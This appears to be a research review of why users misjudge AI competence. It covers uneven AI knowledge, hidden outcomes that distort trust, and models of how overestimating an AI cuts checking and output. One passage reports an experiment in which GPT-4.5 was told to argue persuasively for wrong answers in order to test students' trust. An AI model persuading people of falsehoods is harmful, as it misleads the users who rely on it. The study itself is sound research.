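In Gans's model, using the AI on a task is worth 1 − *v*/*q*, where *v* is the AI's error. A perfect answer is worth 1, and not using the AI is worth 0. The number *q* is the error at which using the AI is worth no more than not using it, so *q* is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and small when they are serious.

A blind user can't see *v* for the task at hand and must use the AI either for everything or for nothing. The average payoff from using it is 1 − 1/(3*λq*), which is at least zero when

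*q* ≥ 1/(3*λ*)

This rule is like the cutoff rule from the first section, except that the user applies it once, to the average task, instead of to each task. A firm using an equally weighted benchmark would think the average error was 1/(6*λ*) and adopt the AI at half the correct cutoff. Just above that mistaken cutoff, the true average payoff is close to −1, so the firm loses about as much on an average task as it would gain from a perfect answer.

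An informed user sees *v* before deciding and uses the AI only where *v* is at most *q*. The payoff for either user depends only on *R* = 3*λq*, which is the tolerated error divided by the average error. A blind user adopts the AI when *R* is at least 1. Gans derives the informed user's average payoff as the integral, over *t* from 0 to 1, of

1 − *s* + (1 + *s*) × e^(−2/*s*), where *s* = 6*t*(1 − *t*) / *R*

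Evaluating the formula at a few values of *R* gives the following table.

| *R* | Blind user's payoff | Informed user's payoff | Share of tasks the informed user gives the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 (does not adopt) | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% |

At the cutoff, the same AI gives the blind user no benefit and the informed user about a third of the greatest possible benefit. The informed user gains by not using it on the 39% of tasks where it would do more harm than good.

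Gans calls the informed user "calibrated", but the user needs a signal that separates good answers from bad ones, and calibration in the usual sense doesn't do that, as the first section noted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a study of how dependable AI agents became over 24 months of model releases, likewise finds that better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can identify the cases where it is likely to fail. Gans's informed user sees the error perfectly, so 0.34 is the most a real signal could be worth at the cutoff. A noisy one would be worth between zero and 0.34.

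### More scale or better signals

Developers improve AI models partly by scaling, or training larger models on more data. In Gans's model, scaling raises *λ* by adding known points at random. Every gap stays the same or shrinks, and the average error falls in proportion to 1/*λ*, but relative unevenness doesn't change. Doubling the pylons turns spans of 2 and 8 metres into spans of 1 and 4, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long ones. With random points, the average gap that a task falls into is twice the average gap, however many points there are.

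Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. His model only partly supports that explanation, because users care about errors larger than they can tolerate. The table implies that the share of tasks with such errors falls from 39% at *R* = 1 to 12% at *R* = 2 and about 1% at *R* = 4. Surprising failures would therefore become rare if the AI kept improving and people kept using it for the same things, but they stay common if people respond by giving it work where mistakes matter more, which lowers *q* and brings *R* back down.

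A better signal complements scaling when the user is below the cutoff and substitutes for it when the user is above. Doubling *λ* from *R* = 0.5 to *R* = 1 gains a blind user nothing and an informed user about 0.16, so below the cutoff scaling helps only users who have the signal. Doubling it again gains the blind user 0.50 but the informed user only about 0.2, because the informed user had already avoided many of the errors that scaling removes. The signal adds 0.34 at the cutoff, 0.05 at *R* = 2 and almost nothing at *R* = 4. Firms therefore gain most from it when the AI is almost good enough to use on everything, which is also when they are most likely to be arguing over whether to adopt it.

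### Learning where the AI is reliable

Without a good signal, users have to learn by trying. In Gans's model, a user checks one answer at a time, gets a noisy measurement of the AI's error on that task, and assumes that similar tasks have similar errors. The user always checks the task they are most uncertain about next. After *n* checks, the remaining uncertainty about the least understood task is at most roughly proportional to *γ*/*n*, where *γ* is the most information that *n* checks could provide.

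The number *γ* grows with *n*, and it grows faster when tasks can differ in more ways. If errors vary across tasks as irregularly as a Brownian path, halving the bound takes about 4 times as many checks when tasks differ along one dimension and about 64 times as many when they differ along five. So a team that feeds the same kind of document into the same template can learn the AI's weak spots fairly quickly, while someone who asks it all sorts of questions may never learn them. An upper bound on uncertainty guarantees that a systematic tester learns at least this fast but doesn't rule out learning faster, so Gans overstates the result by calling it a speed limit on learning.

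Most users won't test an AI systematically, because a failed test on real work costs money. Gans supposes that they delegate a task only when a cautious estimate of the AI's error, their best guess plus a margin for uncertainty, is below *q*. They get no feedback on tasks they never delegate. When a better version arrives, they keep using their old picture of where the AI is reliable. Gans proves that improvements on tasks too far from any they have tried don't affect them until they try those tasks, which some never do. He assumes that a new version is never worse at any task, so these users aren't avoiding a real risk.

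Improvements close to what users already delegate are easier to find. In a gap of length 8 with a *q* of 1, the AI is acceptable within 1.17 of either end and unacceptable in between. A new known point in the middle splits the gap into two of length 4, and the AI is acceptable throughout both. A user who had delegated only tasks within 1.17 of an end would see the error at 1.17 fall from 1 to 0.83, conclude that the neighbouring tasks had probably improved too, and try one.

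The obvious remedy is to retest tasks that the AI used to fail. For AI agents that do scientific research, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends testing each new model on anything that earlier agents were found unable to do.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Real tasks differ in many ways, but Gans puts them on a line, mainly to keep the formulas simple. In an appendix, he replaces gaps with regions of a space with any number of dimensions. A random task is still more likely to land in a large empty region than in a small one, but the factor of two need not hold.

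The assumption that coverage is random matters more. If known points were evenly spaced, there would be no inspection paradox, and if a few gaps were enormous, the factor could be far greater than two. Gans also assumes that tasks fall evenly along the line, regardless of where the known points are. This is probably the weakest assumption for ordinary office work. Common tasks leave more examples for an AI to learn from, so people's work may be concentrated where the gaps are short. If 80% of the walker's steps fell on the bridge's short spans, the average span under a step would be 3.2 metres, below the plain average of 5. Many benchmarks also deliberately include rare or difficult questions, so a firm with routine work could do better than those scores suggest. An average score is therefore unlikely to be exactly right for any firm, and each firm would have to measure whether it is too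 high or too low for its own work.

Gans also assumes that the AI makes the best possible use of what it knows. Real models don't, since a change in wording or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The AI will therefore make some errors on tasks it "knows", and adding more known points may not remove them. His assumption that scaling never makes any task worse is also doubtful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that calibration and robustness generally improved with model size, but consistency often got worse. If that is typical, it makes sense for users to recheck familiar tasks after an upgrade.

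### Is competence becoming more even?

Gans's claim about relative unevenness is hard to test directly because nobody can observe an AI's known points. Researchers have measured unevenness in other ways, and their results depend on the measure.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index based on human performance. It measures how many standard deviations the AI is above or below the human average on each task, caps the result at 3 in either direction, and takes the standard deviation of these numbers across tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is 2.29 and 0.47 above, and the index falls to 0.91. Two tests can't establish a trend, and Morris and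 colleagues leave real estimates to later work. The cap also makes the index fall as AI overtakes people. An AI 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 10 above on another would get an index of 0.

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) come closer to Gans's idea of nearby tasks in *GENSTRAT*. They had twelve language models play 50 newly generated betting games against one another, and measured how much each model's strength jumped between games with similar properties. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model and by far the weakest player, scored 0.35, while the frontier models of April 2026 scored between 0.08 and 0.12. Newer models have played fewer matches, so their scores are too imprecise to show whether the decline continued. The scores are consistent with a model in which scaling shrinks every gap, but because they measure the absolute size of the jumps, they don't show whether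 relative unevenness has changed.

Evidence from ordinary work points to broad improvement in AI. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI answers to text-based tasks from US occupations over 60,000 times. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of answers that were usable without edits rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks. Success still varied by field when all the models were pooled, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation and repair. The study compared tasks by length and field, so an AI could match its results and still succeed at one task while failing another that looks similar.

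Correlations between benchmarks are weaker evidence of even competence than they seem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks, using data on models from 2019 to 2025. So models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. But if every model scored 30 points lower on puzzles than on chemistry, the two scores would be perfectly correlated even though every model was uneven. Epoch AI also notes that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations.

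AI performance relative to people still varies widely by kind of task. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, combined many benchmarks and estimated that by late August 2026 the best models were ahead of committees of experts on scientific knowledge but behind individual experts on abstract puzzles. If the recent trend continues, they will match individual experts on puzzles by spring 2027. The estimates rest on scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark.

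The unevenness also seems to be changing in kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. By November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thought that the unevenness of Anthropic's newest model was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and lay more in taste and judgment. He had asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model later gave confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. These are one user's impressions of one model. If other users find the same, they will have more trouble learning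 where the remaining weak spots are, because a dull lesson is harder to notice than a misread clock.

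## Why experience may leave a wrong belief in place

People who use an AI every day may still hold wrong beliefs about it, because how much they learn depends on which of its answers they later find out were right or wrong. A doctor who uses an AI to read scans learns whether it was right about a patient if a biopsy follows. If the patient is sent home instead, the doctor may not find out for years, or ever.

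### Outcomes that stay hidden

Two hypothetical clinics each see ten patients. At both, the doctors order a biopsy whenever the AI recommends one and never otherwise.

| | Clinic where disease is rare | Clinic where disease is common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biopsy, disease found | 2 | 4 |
| Biopsy, no disease | 2 | 1 |
| No biopsy, patient healthy | 6 | 1 |
| No biopsy, patient ill | 0 | 4 |
| AI's true competence | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
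| Competence the doctors see | 2 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

The doctors at the first clinic would conclude that the AI is right half the time, when it is right 80% of the time. Those at the second clinic would make the opposite mistake. Seeing more patients would only make the doctors surer of the wrong number, because they still wouldn't find out about the AI's correct all-clears at the first clinic or its missed cases at the second.

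Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It arises when a decision determines what people later find out. A lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. Similarly, a worker who throws away the AI's draft and writes a new one never learns whether the customer would have been happy with the draft. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theory of workers who misjudge their AI tools. It gives this problem as one reason the misjudgements persist, and argues that repeated use alone can't fully remove it.

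### A supervisor who may never find out

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a doctor who sees patients one after another and supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy for each. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, who believes it is better with probability *b*. The doctor forms an independent opinion of each patient and combines it with the machine's, giving the machine's more weight the higher *b* is. If the resulting chance of disease reaches a fixed cutoff, the doctor orders a biopsy. Because the stakes are high, the doctor always makes the best choice for the current patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

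After a biopsy, the doctor compares the result with the machine's recommendation and updates the odds that the machine is better, *b* / (1 − *b*), by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a better machine would have recommended this) / (chance that a worse machine would have)

Both chances are for a patient with that biopsy result. Without a biopsy, the odds do not change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, a term from medical research, where doctors often confirm a test's result in only some of the patients who took it.

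Suppose a better machine is right for 90% of patients, ill or healthy, a worse one for 60%, and the doctor alone for 75%. A correct recommendation then multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The doctor's belief *b* that the machine is better tends to rise if more than about 77% of the recommendations the doctor can verify are correct, and to fall if fewer are. If the doctor's cutoff for a biopsy equals the average rate of disease, the doctor follows the machine in a disagreement when *b* is above one half and overrules it when *b* is below.

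De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this doctor with two simpler ones. One decides on biopsies without looking at the machine's recommendations, checks those recommendations against the results afterwards, and always learns the truth. Because the machine doesn't influence who gets a biopsy, the doctor sees it get 90% right if it is better and 60% right if it is worse.

A doctor who never overrules the machine can become sure of a wrong belief about which of them is better. At a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, a machine that is better than the doctor recommends biopsies for 18 ill patients and 8 healthy ones out of every 100 patients. The doctor learns only the biopsy results, sees that the machine was right in 18 cases out of 26, or 69%, and gradually becomes sure that it is worse. At a clinic where 80% of patients are ill, a machine that is worse than the doctor recommends biopsies for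 48 ill patients and 8 healthy ones out of every 100. The doctor sees that it was right in 86% of those cases and becomes sure that it is better.

The doctor who weighs both opinions switches between these two ways of working. With a better machine and 20% of patients ill, the machine appears to be right only 69% of the time while the doctor follows it, so *b* falls. Once *b* drops below one half, the doctor relies on personal judgement and sees the machine get 90% right, so *b* rises again. This cycle repeats forever. With a worse machine and 80% of patients ill, a doctor who follows the machine sees it get 86% right and trusts it more, while a doctor who overrules it sees it get 60% right and trusts it less. The doctor eventually becomes certain one way or the other, depending on the starting belief and luck.

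| Share of patients who are ill | Doctor never overrules the machine | Doctor weighs both opinions, machine is better | Doctor weighs both opinions, machine is worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 28% | Concludes that it is worse | Hesitates forever | Learns the truth |
| 28% to 70% | Learns the truth | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| Above 70% | Concludes that it is better | Learns the truth | Learns the truth or settles on the false belief that it is better |

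A doctor who weighs both opinions never becomes permanently sure that a better machine is worse, because overruling the machine reveals how good it is. This can fail if the doctor gives the machine's errors more weight than Bayes' rule allows. If 20% of patients are ill, a doctor who counts each error as more than about 2.6 errors ends up sure that the better machine is worse. The extra weight can also help the doctor spot a worse machine. If 80% of patients are ill, counting each error as 1.8 errors is enough for the doctor to always recognise one.

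The endless hesitation depends on the doctor ignoring available evidence. If a doctor who is usually right keeps agreeing with the machine's all-clears, the machine is probably good, even though no biopsy confirms them. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that a doctor who takes full account of such cases always learns the truth. In the example with 20% of patients ill, giving these cases about a fifth of their proper weight is enough, so the doctor hesitates forever only by almost completely disregarding them. A busy doctor might well do that, but a hospital that records every recommendation has less reason to.

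### When the AI changes

The AI in this model never changes, but AI companies release new models every few months. Qi and Wang point out that workers may not learn as fast as the technology changes. In the first section's example, a firm should give a task to the AI if its competence exceeds 81%. Suppose a worker has seen the AI get a task right 30 times out of 40, and correctly keeps the task. Then a new version arrives that is right 90% of the time. The worker tries it 20 times, sees about 18 correct results and adds them to the old ones. The estimate is now 48 out of 60, or 80%, so the worker still keeps the task. Each time the worker does it, the firm spends $18 more than it should. A worker who has stopped trying the AI on this task would still estimate its competence at 75%.

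New models are usually better than old ones, so outdated beliefs tend to be underestimates. Progress also corrects some overestimates by accident. For example, someone who wrongly thought the old version was right 90% of the time becomes correct if the new version reaches that accuracy.

In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. By February 2026, METR estimated that developers from that trial who joined a later study took about 18% less time with AI, and that newly recruited developers took about 4% less (METR, 2026). Both estimates are imprecise, and the 18% estimate is compatible with anything from 38% less time to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain may be larger, because the later study missed developers and tasks that AI helps most. A manager who still relied on the 2025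 result would probably be underestimating the tools.

When people change their opinion of an AI after a new release, that is weak evidence that they have a more accurate idea of what it can do. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about chatbots, found that opinions kept changing after a release and also depended on who could get access to the new model and how attached people were to the old one.

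### Where outcomes are quick and visible

Beliefs should improve when people find out quickly, and in every case, whether the AI was right. A developer who runs an AI's code through automated tests soon knows whether it passes, even if the code looked doubtful. Other workers can get similar feedback by deliberately testing the AI.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much such feedback matters. In their largest experiment, students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and some then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. With each student, the AI argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been sure of.

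| | AI was right four times | AI was wrong four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Students who did not | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Without feedback, students followed an AI that had always been wrong about as readily as one that had always been right. In another experiment, trust began high and fell only when students saw mistakes. But students with a good AI learned from feedback to rely on it, and two thirds of them then gave up a correct answer the first time the AI was wrong.

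Ordinary use may mislead people less than this, because the AI had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, even with false information. The students, all from one university, were also somewhat able to resist false arguments. In the first conversation of an experiment without feedback, the AI disagreed with students on questions where they had been confident. It persuaded 88% of them when it was right, but only 54% when it was wrong.

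People learn slowly even with feedback every time. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people found out after each of 30 answers whether the AI had been right. Their beliefs about its competence moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried beliefs from one kind of task to the next, although the AI's competence differed between tasks. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of another.

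*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes these data and finds that 67.3% of the stated beliefs didn't change after feedback. The ones that did change moved at nearly the Bayesian rate, though selecting only the beliefs that changed makes people look more responsive than they are. Some of this inertia is probably harmless. For part of the data, the benchmark gives a person's starting belief the weight of ten earlier observations. Someone who starts at 70% should therefore rise only to 73% after a success, and a person who thinks in round numbers would stay at 70%.

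### Feedback on the wrong thing

A developer can test whether code works but can't observe how long the job would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's 2025 trial still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar mistake on small tasks such as arithmetic and short pieces of writing. People expected a chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, which could be due to chance. On the easiest tasks it slowed them down by 10 seconds, largely because of the time spent typing or pasting in the request. Yu and colleagues then had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were more inclined to think it was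 faster. In this experiment, experience strengthened the wrong belief. The experiment covered only a single session, so the effect may fade over weeks of use.

Developers have some idea of where AI helps them. Using data from METR's later study, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI produced a speedup of 12% on tasks developers had expected it to shorten substantially, and 6% overall. Developers may therefore be better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps than at judging the size of the gain.

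Knowing about past misjudgements might help more than further use of AI. When METR (2026) surveyed workers in May about how much AI had increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects its staff had in mind the gap between perceived and measured gains. The staff may also do work that AI helps with less, so this is weak evidence.

### Do long-standing users judge AI better?

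There is less evidence on longer experience. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which drew on users' accounts of AI's made-up answers, found that these users had not lost trust in AI altogether. Many deliberately used it less for academic or professional work, where accuracy is critical, and checked its answers when a mistake would be serious. These responses are sensible, but users' accounts can't show whether their trust matches the AI's competence.

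In a report from March 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for its Claude chatbot at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier group was about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, after controls for the task, the model and the country. They were also less likely to hand Claude a whole task and more likely to work through it step by step. They may have learned where Claude needs help. But Claude itself judged which conversations were successful, and people who signed up early may have been more skilled from the start. The comparison also leaves out everyone who gave up. Someone who tried Claude a year earlier, decided it was useless and never came back might underestimate it more than anyone in the sample.

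## How overestimating an AI reduces checking and output

A worker who overestimates an AI may give it the right tasks and still lose output by checking its work too little. The cutoff rule in the first section kept checking effort fixed. Qi and Wang let the worker choose how much to check, and find that a better AI can then lower the output of a worker who overestimates it.

### How long to check

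The worker has *C* hours and can start as many projects as fit into them. Each project takes a setup time *t*₀, after which the AI attempts it. The AI's competence is 1 − exp(−*αs*). Here *s* is the AI's scale, the logarithm of its size or computing power, and *α* is how well scale turns into success. If *α* is 0.3, for example, ten times the computing power halves the error rate. The worker then checks the result for *t* hours and corrects a wrong one with probability 1 − exp(−*t*), so one hour fixes 63% of errors and two hours fix 86%. (Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.)

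A project fails only if the AI gets it wrong and the worker doesn't fix it. It therefore succeeds with probability

1 − exp(−*αs* − *t*)

Output is this probability times the number of projects, *C* / (*t* + *t*₀). The worker can't tell in advance which results are wrong, so they spend the same time checking each project.

Checking for longer raises the chance of success at the rate exp(−*αs* − *t*) per hour. It also takes time from other projects, which produce (1 − exp(−*αs* − *t*)) / (*t* + *t*₀) successes per hour. The worker should keep checking until these two rates are equal, which happens when

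*t* + *t*₀ + 1 = exp(*αs* + *t*)

At that point, output is *C* / (*t* + *t*₀ + 1). As *αs* grows, the best checking time shrinks, reaching zero when *αs* = ln(1 + *t*₀).

Take a setup time of one hour. Without AI, the best working time after setup is 1.15 hours, and output is 0.318*C*. A worker who knows the AI's competence should stop checking when *αs* reaches ln 2, or 0.693. A worker who believes *α* is twice its true value stops when *αs* is only 0.347, where the AI's competence is 29% and the worker thinks it is 50%. In a 40-hour week at that scale:

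| | Hours per project | Projects | Share that succeed | Successes | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2.15 | 18.6 | 68% | 12.7 | 0.318*C* |
| AI, correct belief | 1.61 | 24.8 | 62% | 15.3 | 0.382*C* |
| AI, *α* doubled | 1.00 | 40.0 | 29% | 11.7 | 0.293*C* |

The overconfident worker starts over twice as many projects as someone without AI and finishes fewer of them successfully.

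Even the worker with correct beliefs has a lower success rate than the worker without AI. In this model a failed project earns nothing but does no damage, so the worker does better by accepting more failures in order to start more projects. The success rate keeps falling until the AI's competence reaches 50%, at which point the worker stops checking. Qi and Wang call everything beyond that point the "Artificial General Intelligence" regime, an odd label because the AI can still be wrong up to half the time.

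### Why a better AI can lower output

The next table shows output as a share of *C* as the AI improves, for a worker with correct beliefs, one who thinks *α* is twice its true value and one who thinks it is half. Output without AI is 0.318 throughout.

| AI's true competence | Correct belief | *α* doubled | *α* halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.334 | 0.332 | 0.334 |
| 20% | 0.356 | 0.338 | 0.353 |
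| 29% | 0.382 | 0.293 | 0.376 |
| 40% | 0.428 | 0.400 | 0.409 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.517 |

A better AI gets more projects right, which always raises output, and it leads the worker to check less. A worker who underestimates the AI checks too much, so checking less also raises output. This is why Qi and Wang find that underestimation slows the gains from a better AI but doesn't reverse them.

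A worker who overestimates the AI already checks too little, so each further cut in checking as the AI improves does harm. At first the AI's improvement outweighs that harm. In the example, output peaks at 0.338*C* when the AI's competence is about 18%, then falls until competence reaches 29%, where the worker stops checking. Above 29%, output rises again with competence because there is no checking left to cut. Qi and Wang call the decline a scaling paradox.

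Output provably falls whenever the worker overestimates *α* by enough, and the threshold depends on the setup time. For a setup time of one hour, the worker must overestimate *α* by about 40% for output to fall, which means stopping when the AI's true competence is 39% or less while believing it is 50%. For output to drop below what the worker could produce without AI, the overestimate must be about 81%. These errors are large, but not much larger than those people made about ChatGPT's ability at mathematics.

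The range where AI does worse than no AI is also narrow, from a competence of about 27% to 32% for the worker who doubles *α*. Above about 41%, halving *α* reduces output more than doubling it does. Above 50%, overestimation doesn't reduce output at all, because a worker with correct beliefs wouldn't check either. Overestimation is therefore the worse error only while checking still raises output a lot.

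### Why the firm loses more than output

The firm also pays for each AI run. Qi and Wang assume that the cost of a run rises with the AI's scale, as it does when a provider charges by usage, and that the worker ignores this cost. Suppose that a successful project earns the firm $100 after the worker's pay, and that a run costs $10. At a competence of 29%, a worker with correct beliefs makes 24.8 runs a week and earns the firm $1,282. A worker who believes *α* is twice its true value makes 40 runs and earns it $772. Output falls by 23%, and profit falls by 40% because the firm also pays for more runs. Without AI, the firm would earn $1,271.

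These bills have grown large enough that some companies now cap AI use. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, reported that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 of AI use a month. In June, Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, listed Meta and AT&T among other companies with caps and noted that Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard of its heaviest users. Such a leaderboard encourages employees to run the AI more often, as overestimating it does. A cap limits the bill, but employees can still reach it without checking the AI's work.

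The firm's interest and the worker's differ even when the worker's beliefs are correct. The firm wants more checking on fewer projects, since each project it avoids starting saves $10. In the example it would like 47 minutes of checking per project, and the worker chooses 37. (Huang and colleagues also have workers who check too little without any mistaken belief.)

Mild underestimation can therefore help the firm. Qi and Wang derive the belief that makes the worker do exactly what the firm wants. It can be written as

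believed error rate = true error rate / (1 − cost of a run / earnings from a success)

Here that is 0.707 / 0.9, or 79%, so the firm's ideal worker believes the AI's competence is 21% when it is 29%. Any belief between about 11% and 29% earns the firm at least as much as a correct one. But the firm gains at most $12 a week this way, less than 1% of its profit. A manager who has to choose between sceptical and enthusiastic staff should prefer the sceptical ones, but the model is not a reason to make staff sceptical on purpose.

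### Charging workers and correcting beliefs

Qi and Wang analyse two remedies, mostly through numerical examples. One is to charge workers part of the cost of each run. They cite a Deloitte survey in which 31% of the UK employees who used generative AI at work paid for it themselves. Some workers therefore already bear this cost, though seldom as a deliberate policy.

Charging workers for each AI run makes extra projects less attractive, so workers check more. Suppose a run costs a tenth of what the worker receives for a success, and the worker pays all of it. A worker with correct beliefs then checks for 47 minutes, which is what the firm wants. A worker who believes *α* is twice its true value checks for 12 minutes instead of none, and output rises from 11.7 successes a week to 14.0.

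This remedy backfires when workers stop using the AI. Those who underestimate it expect to gain less from each run, so they give it up at a lower charge. In the example, a worker who believes *α* is half its true value stops using the AI if charged more than about 55% of the cost, and output falls from 15.0 successes a week to 12.7. The worker who believes *α* is twice its true value would keep using it even if charged more than twice its full cost. When charged the full cost, that worker is left with less than they would earn without AI and doesn't realise it.

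Qi and Wang therefore recommend charging workers who overestimate the AI a larger share of the cost of its runs and those who underestimate it a smaller share, with the firm absorbing more of the cost when runs are expensive. That's hard to do in a team with mixed opinions, since the firm would have to know who believes what. The model also leaves out the possibility that workers respond to the charge by asking for higher pay or leaving.

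The other remedy is to correct workers' beliefs, for example by showing them how often the AI fails on their own kind of task. In this model, correcting a belief never lowers output, and correcting an overestimate never lowers the firm's profit. But teaching a mildly sceptical worker that the AI is better than they think can lower profit, because the worker then checks less and starts more projects. In the example, the firm loses $12 a week when a worker moves from its preferred belief of 21% to the true 29%. Correcting a severe underestimate raises profit.

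Correcting beliefs looks like the safer remedy for firms that can't tell whether their workers overestimate or underestimate the AI. Its possible cost here is small, and correcting a large overestimate gains $510 a week.

### How far the model can be trusted

Qi and Wang test none of this on workers, and several of their assumptions affect the conclusions.

The projects are all alike, so a worker can only be wrong about the AI's overall competence. Qi and Wang argue that the mechanism would still hold if projects differed, which is probably right, but workers could then also misjudge which projects need checking. Suppose a worker must do equal numbers of two kinds of project, on which the AI's competence is 10% and 50%. With correct beliefs, output is 0.396*C*. If the worker swaps the two figures, the average belief is still correct, but output falls to 0.349*C*.

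The model also assumes that a person is as good at fixing the AI's errors as at doing the same work from scratch. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. On 122 questions where an AI had low confidence, people who saw its top two answers did 17.4 points better than people without help when the AI was right and 5.3 points better when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. If people tend to miss the same errors as the AI, checking would catch fewer errors than the model assumes, and an overconfident worker would lose less by skipping it.

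The paradox also assumes that the misperception stays fixed. A worker who believes *α* is twice its true value and stops checking expects 20 successes from 40 projects but gets fewer than 12. Anyone who sees the results within days would notice such a gap, so the paradox is most plausible where errors surface late or elsewhere, as with reports that nobody reads closely for months.

The model's most serious omission is the cost of errors. Suppose a successful project earns $100, a failed one costs $900, and the worker takes this into account. A worker with correct beliefs then stops checking only at a competence of 95%, while one who doubles *α* stops at 78%. Ignoring the cost of AI runs, a week's work at 78% competence is worth $941 with correct beliefs and $654 without AI. The overconfident worker produces 31 successes and 9 failures that week, and loses more than $4,900. In the original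 model, overestimation is dangerous at competences of 18% to 32%, where few firms would use an AI. Adding an error cost moves the danger to a range where many firms do use one.

In the rival model in Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the worker has no fixed stock of hours and minimises the total time a task takes, including the time somebody later spends on errors that got through. Checking finds errors at the same exponential rate as in Qi and Wang's model. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and an error that gets through takes up ten hours later. The worker should then check any AI that is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. As long as the AI's error rate is above that level, a worker with correct beliefs lets errors through in 0.85% of tasks however good the AI is, because they check less as the AI improves.

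A worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but total time rises by 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Believing that the AI errs ten times more often than it does adds about 7 minutes. In both Lijo's model and Qi and Wang's, overestimating the AI makes work faster but worse. The paradox that a better AI can lead to worse results is less general. In Lijo's model, a better AI always reduces total time if the worker's belief stays wrong by the same factor, and can increase it only if that factor grows as the AI improves. Qi and Wang's model assumes such growth, since doubling *α* means believing the error rate is 25% when it is 50%, and 1% when it is 10%.

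Lijo tested how a false belief about the error rate affects an AI reviewer. A Claude model checked business briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, after its instructions stated the cost of a check and of a missed error. Of the 40 briefs, 30% contained an error. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked up every figure and no finished briefs were wrong. When told 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong. All the missed errors were in figures it hadn't looked up. The reviewer was mostly doing the arithmetic in its instructions, and it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the theoretical model predicts gradual changes. The experiment shows that a false error rate can mislead an AI pipeline, but it provides no evidence about people.

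### Counting shared evidence twice

In Qi and Wang's model, AI does harm because workers misjudge how good it is, but *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes a harm that remains even when they judge it correctly. For example, a doctor and an AI may both base a diagnosis on the same X-ray, and the doctor may then take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, an error economists call correlation neglect.

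In the model, people and AI estimate an unknown number from a common pool of clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, measures how informative someone's clues are. The person gives the AI's estimate the weight it would deserve if the overlap were zero. The average squared error is then

1 / *T* + 2 × overlap × AI's precision / *T*²

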